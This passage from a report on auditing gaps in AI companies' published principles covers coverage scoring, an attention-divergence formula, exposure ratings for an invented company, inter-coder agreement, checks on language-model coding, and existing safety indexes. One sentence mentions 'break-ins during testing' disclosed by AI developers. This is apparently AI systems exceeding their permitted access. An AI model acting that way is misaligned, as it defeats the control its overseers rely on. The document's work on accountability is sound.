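Existing checklists are a poor source for the audit list. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 938 tools in an OECD catalogue, including 24 certification marks. Very few of the tools dealt with environmental impact, and the marks concentrated on testing and operation, with little attention to design and data collection. A list built from company policies, like the one in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, repeats the policies' gaps. Part of the audit list should come from outside the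 AI field, from lawsuits, union complaints and planning objections, and from asking the people on the second list what they would add.

### Scoring coverage

For each clause, the auditor notes whom it binds, what activity it covers, whom it protects, any exceptions and what happens after a breach. The auditor then scores how well the documents together cover each area. Hung and colleagues used a three-point rubric from the MIT mapping project. The examples here are invented.

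| Score | Test | Example for data labellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, none | The text never mentions the risk | A promise to benefit everyone |
| 2, minimal | A few sentences at most, with no specific measures | "We value the people who label our data" |
| 3, good | Explicit measures with clear procedures, typically at least a paragraph | A minimum hourly wage, with an outside check of payslips twice a year |

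A set of principles covers a risk only if the text addresses the risk itself. For example, a document that sets up an oversight board doesn't cover governance failure unless it describes how the board could fail.

The auditor should score each exception in its own row. If a company bans surveillance except by the police, it should get a 3 for ordinary customers and a 1 for the police.

The rubric also gives higher scores for detail, whether or not a promise binds anyone. On the stricter scale that Franklin used, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy averages 2.3 out of 3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act. But a 3 requires enforcement, and no voluntary text received one on any risk. Only 2% of all scores were 3s. A single number can't show both how detailed a promise is and how binding it is, so the auditor should separately record whether the verb is "will" or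 "may consider", who judges a breach, and what happens after one.

### The MIT formula

To compare federal documents with the experts' ratings, Hung and colleagues calculated an attention divergence for each pair of a risk and a sector:

> AD = v − s

Here *v* is the experts' rating of how vulnerable the sector is to the risk, converted from a scale of 1 to 5 to a scale of 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. The sector's share of attention, *s*, is the proportion of documents mentioning the risk that also mention the sector. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud (5), so *v* is (5 − 1)/4 = 1. Only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so *s* is 0.2 and the divergence is 0.8.

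Each sector's score is the square root of the average of its 24 squared divergences. Squaring gives large gaps more weight. A sector with a divergence of 0.4 on every risk would score 0.4, while one with 0.8 on half the risks and none on the rest would score 0.57, although both have an average gap of 0.4. Squaring also removes the minus sign, so a sector with much more attention than its rating calls for would score high too.

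A second version of the formula accounts for detail by replacing *s* with the square root of *s* × *d*, where *d* is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the share of the documents on that risk and sector that score a 3. The 0.1 gives some credit for passing mentions.

The scores are useful only for ranking. The formula counts a shortfall unless every document mentions a sector rated 5, although the rating doesn't mean that every document should. As a result, nearly every pair gets a positive score. The formula also shares the mapping's limits, since the archive leaves out most general law and attention in documents doesn't guarantee protection.

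### Rating exposure

A single company publishes too few documents for a share of documents to mean much, so an audit of one company can use the coverage score instead. Coverage is (score − 1)/2 and exposure is (rating − 1)/4, so both run from 0 to 1. The gap is exposure minus coverage. A gap of 1 means the activity is central to the company but its commitments never mention it.

An exposure rating of 1 could mean no activity, 3 a regular activity with some money or people at stake, and 5 a main source of revenue or a serious danger to many people. Raters can find evidence in investor filings, contract announcements, lawsuits and supplier lists. They shouldn't see the coverage scores. The experts in the MIT survey answered anonymously over three rounds, so that nobody's reputation would sway the others. A panel of five could copy this method and use the median rating.

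A company and its neighbours can have very different stakes in the same activity. Water may be a trivial cost to a data-centre owner but a serious matter for a dry county. The panel should rate both stakes and use the higher figure, or the audit will repeat the bias of investor filings.

### Eight areas at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, now sells software that analyses camera footage and a chatbot that many teenagers use. It buys data labelling from suppliers and trained the chatbot partly on books. An auditor scores all its public documents together.

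| Area | Coverage score (1–3) | Exposure rating (1–5) | Coverage (0–1) | Exposure (0–1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data labellers' conditions | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Creators' consent | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Children | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Models in internal testing | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tracking people | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Energy and water | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
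| Bias | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Military use | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Tracking is Larkfield's biggest business, but it ties for fifth on the list because the company's promise not to track people without consent is detailed. Then the auditor finds an order form with a border agency that allows tracking without consent and overrides any company policy. If the agency is the only tracking customer, the promise no longer covers any of the business. The coverage score drops to 1, the gap rises from 0 to 1, and tracking moves to the top of the list. If the agency accounts for 60% of the tracking business, average coverage is 0.4 and the gap is 0.6, which puts tracking second, behind data labellers. Larkfield's website is the same whether the agency accounts for all, some or none of the tracking business.

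The ranking also depends on how much credit a passing mention gets, which is half in this formula. If it got only a quarter, the gap for children would double to 0.5, level with creators. An auditor should try both values and report which gaps stay near the top, as the gap for data labellers does here.

### Recording the reasons

An auditor who finds a large gap should test the possible explanations one at a time. Larkfield might say it left out its labellers because labour law protects them, but that fails if its suppliers use independent contractors who have no right to a minimum wage. Larkfield probably knows about the labellers if it has a department that buys labelling, and brevity doesn't explain the gap if its principles run to 12 pages and include a paragraph on office recycling. It may still have copied the gap from another set of principles.

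An audit should record an explanation for each omission. Entries such as "covered in another document" and "doesn't apply" need a quotation or a fact to support them. "Self-interest" needs its own evidence, such as a draft that contained the promise or a deletion just before a contract. If no explanation fits, the right entry is "unexplained".

### Checking that coders agree

Someone else should be able to apply the same rules and get nearly the same scores. The simplest test is the share of decisions on which two coders agree, but some of that agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

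Suppose Ana and Ben each check whether five Larkfield documents cover the eight areas, which makes 40 decisions.

| | Ben: covered | Ben: omitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: covered | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Ana: omitted | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Total | 16 | 24 | 40 |

Ana and Ben agree on 34 of 40 decisions, or 85%. Ana marks 45% as covered and Ben marks 40%, so by chance they would both choose "covered" 18% of the time (0.45 × 0.40) and both choose "omitted" 33% of the time (0.55 × 0.60). Chance agreement is therefore 51%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or 0.69.

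Now suppose the documents cover almost nothing. Ana and Ben agree on 33 omissions and one covered area, and disagree on the same six decisions as before. Raw agreement is still 85%, but chance agreement is now 82% and kappa falls to 0.17. Gap audits will often have this problem because omissions are common. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study that coded incidents involving AI agents, reports kappas between 0.32 and 0.47, and advises reading kappa alongside raw agreement when most cases fall into one category.

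Two coders scored every decision in the White House study and agreed on 363 of 480, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this agreement substantial, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.5 if both coders gave points at about the final average rate of 53%. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments, so a low kappa can be evidence that a text is vague.

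### Coding with language models

A language model can code hundreds of documents, and recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 models and three doctoral students the same instructions for 14 yes-or-no tasks from political science, with 100 texts each. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is like kappa but works for more than two coders. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average agreement with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the students averaged 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The students had no training or practice round, so a trained team would probably have done better.

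Other recent studies report similar or higher figures. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a survey of software research, found a kappa of 0.72 between its model and people on 350 cases. In *Same violence, different answer* (2026), which tested how chatbots respond to questions about abusive relationships, kappa ranged from 0.91 for the overall rating of an answer to 0.65 for whether the answer countered self-blame. An auditor therefore has to measure agreement on each question separately and can't rely on another study's figure. The sample must also be large enough to estimate agreement precisely. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 between a model and one human rater on 100 random answers, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.93.

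Clear instructions help more than clever prompting. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task, with better definitions and guidance on mixed cases, agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several models reached 0.54 or more, though two small ones got worse. The models also disagreed with one another mostly about texts that divided the students, so an auditor can use those disagreements to choose which passages a person should read.

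None of these studies looked for omissions in company commitments, where the model has to establish that a long document never mentions something. The model that the MIT AI Risk Initiative used tended to over-report coverage. The following checks should catch most such errors:

- Two people write the rules and practise on a few documents, then test the rules on documents that nobody has used for practice.
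- Models from at least two developers code everything and supply a quotation for each score of 2 or 3. A simple program confirms that the quotation is in the document.
- A person reads every passage on which the models disagree.
- A second person codes a random quarter without seeing the first results. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), a study of AI policies at Australian universities, did this for 75 of its 300 decisions, and also checked the page reference for each deciding quotation.
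- Someone rereads a random sample of the 1s, which have no quotation to check. If 60 of them contain no mistake, the error rate is probably below 5%.

Using more than one developer's models also reduces a conflict of interest, since a company's model shouldn't be the only one used to assess that company's promises. Each of the two coding models in *Same violence, different answer* came from the same developer as one of the chatbots under study, so it mattered that human coders confirmed those chatbots' scores.

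### Publishing and repeating

The published audit should include the reference list, every score with its quotation, the documents that the auditor couldn't read, and the disagreements between coders. Wang and colleagues released all 480 of their scores with reasons and links. The company should get a chance to correct factual errors before publication, but not to negotiate the scores. A ranked list of gaps is more useful than a total, because in a total a company could offset its silence on labellers with three pages on bias.

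Audits also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading AI developers, recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. In a gap audit, auditors should recheck the affected areas whenever the organization revises its principles, enters a new line of business, signs a large government contract or has a serious incident.

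### What existing assessments would miss

Several outside groups already score AI companies. Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They used only information the companies had released themselves, so a leaked contract would not have changed a score.

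The Foundation Model Transparency Index by Wan and colleagues covers the whole supply chain. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index measures disclosure, so a company that disclosed very low wages would earn the same point as one that disclosed good wages.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to judging conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators as evidence, and no company scored above a C+ overall. The July edition, the fourth, was the first to include indicators for military use and for the handling of major safety incidents. Its evidence ends on 3 June, so it doesn't cover the break-ins during testing that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the next month.

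Larkfield's eight areas show how little the three overlap.

| Area | Wang and colleagues | Wan and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data labellers | No | Pay, location and protections | No |
| Creators | No | Licensed sources and payment for them | No |
| Children | Steps to protect them | No specific indicator | Only through incidents |
| Internal testing | Testing before release | Testing before release | Monitoring and control of internal use |
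| Tracking people | Only as privacy in general | Only as part of the usage policy | Surveillance for military customers |
| Energy and water | No | Energy, carbon and water for the final training run | No |
| Bias | Reports on societal risks | Risk evaluations | Safety benchmarks |
| Military use | No | The five largest government contracts | Yes, since 2026 |

The first column has the most gaps because Wang and colleagues tested only whether companies kept their commitments, so their method can't find anything that the White House and the companies left out. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its measures of current harm leave out environmental impact and the concentration of power, and that it has to assume official company reports are truthful. Even the subjects it covers can have little effect on the grade. Military use is one of nine indicators in one of six domains, so it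 would decide about 2% of a company's overall grade if experts weighted the indicators equally, though they can give it more weight.

None of the three compares coverage with exposure, and none systematically checks whether a contract overrides a published promise.

### How an audit can go wrong

A company that knows which areas an audit covers can write one sentence for each. Wan and colleagues found that five of the biggest developers, all members of the same industry group, scored in the exact middle of their index. They suggest that such companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. The auditor can make box-ticking harder by keeping a core of areas fixed, so that results stay comparable over time, and changing the rest without notice.

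Scoring rules can also award undeserved points. Companies scored highest on the White House commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images, with 14 of the 16 getting full credit. Many of them made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to mark. Among the eight that did, the average was 84%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A "doesn't apply" code would solve the first problem. The second needs a rule for contradictory evidence, such as separately noting any practice that works against the promise.

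An auditor has a reason to find few faults if the company it audits pays it and might hire it again. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the expert panel complained that the outside reviewers whom developers used were not truly "independent". The 2026 edition therefore surveyed companies about their financial ties to each evaluator. Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of such ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

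These safeguards would help, but a gap audit needs them less than a safety audit does, because a university or union can read public documents at its own expense. The exception is the search for overrides, which requires private contracts that only the company or a regulator can make available. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, based partly on such access, and consider the two highest not yet feasible. They want auditors to examine misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. An excellent audit of those risks could still overlook data labellers, energy use and creators.

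### Requiring companies to explain

A stronger remedy is a duty to explain each omission. Clarke (2019), a privacy consultant in Australia, did something similar voluntarily. After combining ideas from 26 earlier documents into a set of AI principles, Clarke published a separate page on the ideas left out, explaining that they were outside the principles' scope or that there was no apparent way to put them into practice. British listed companies have long followed a comparable "comply or explain" rule on corporate governance.

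The duty would replace an omission with a statement that others can check. If Larkfield wrote that wage law protects its labellers, a reporter could look up the law, and a false explanation might count as deception under consumer law. But companies would soon learn to repeat "not material to our business" for each omission. Whoever wrote the list would have a lot of power, and industry would want a say in it. If the duty applied only to companies with published principles, some might withdraw them, much as Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts for greenwash, so it would work better if it applied to every developer above a certain size.

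Wang and colleagues propose that commitments state what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and that companies publish a progress report, for instance six months after signing. This narrower proposal would make existing promises easier to check but would not address missing ones.

Another option is to make companies report harm to other people as well as risks to investors. Companies almost never warned of social harms such as disinformation in their US securities filings, and the law mostly didn't require them to. EU sustainability reporting law already requires both kinds of information from the large companies it covers, an approach called double materiality. Social harms are hard to measure, though, and no company can say how much disinformation its model caused last year.

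Companies could report facts they already know, such as how many minors use a chatbot, how much water each site consumes, and the lowest hourly rate any supplier pays for labelling. This would give auditors exposure data they now have to guess. Companies would object that competitors and plaintiffs would use the figures too. Companies could send the figures to a regulator in confidence, as California requires for summaries of internal-use risks, but then outside auditors would not see them.
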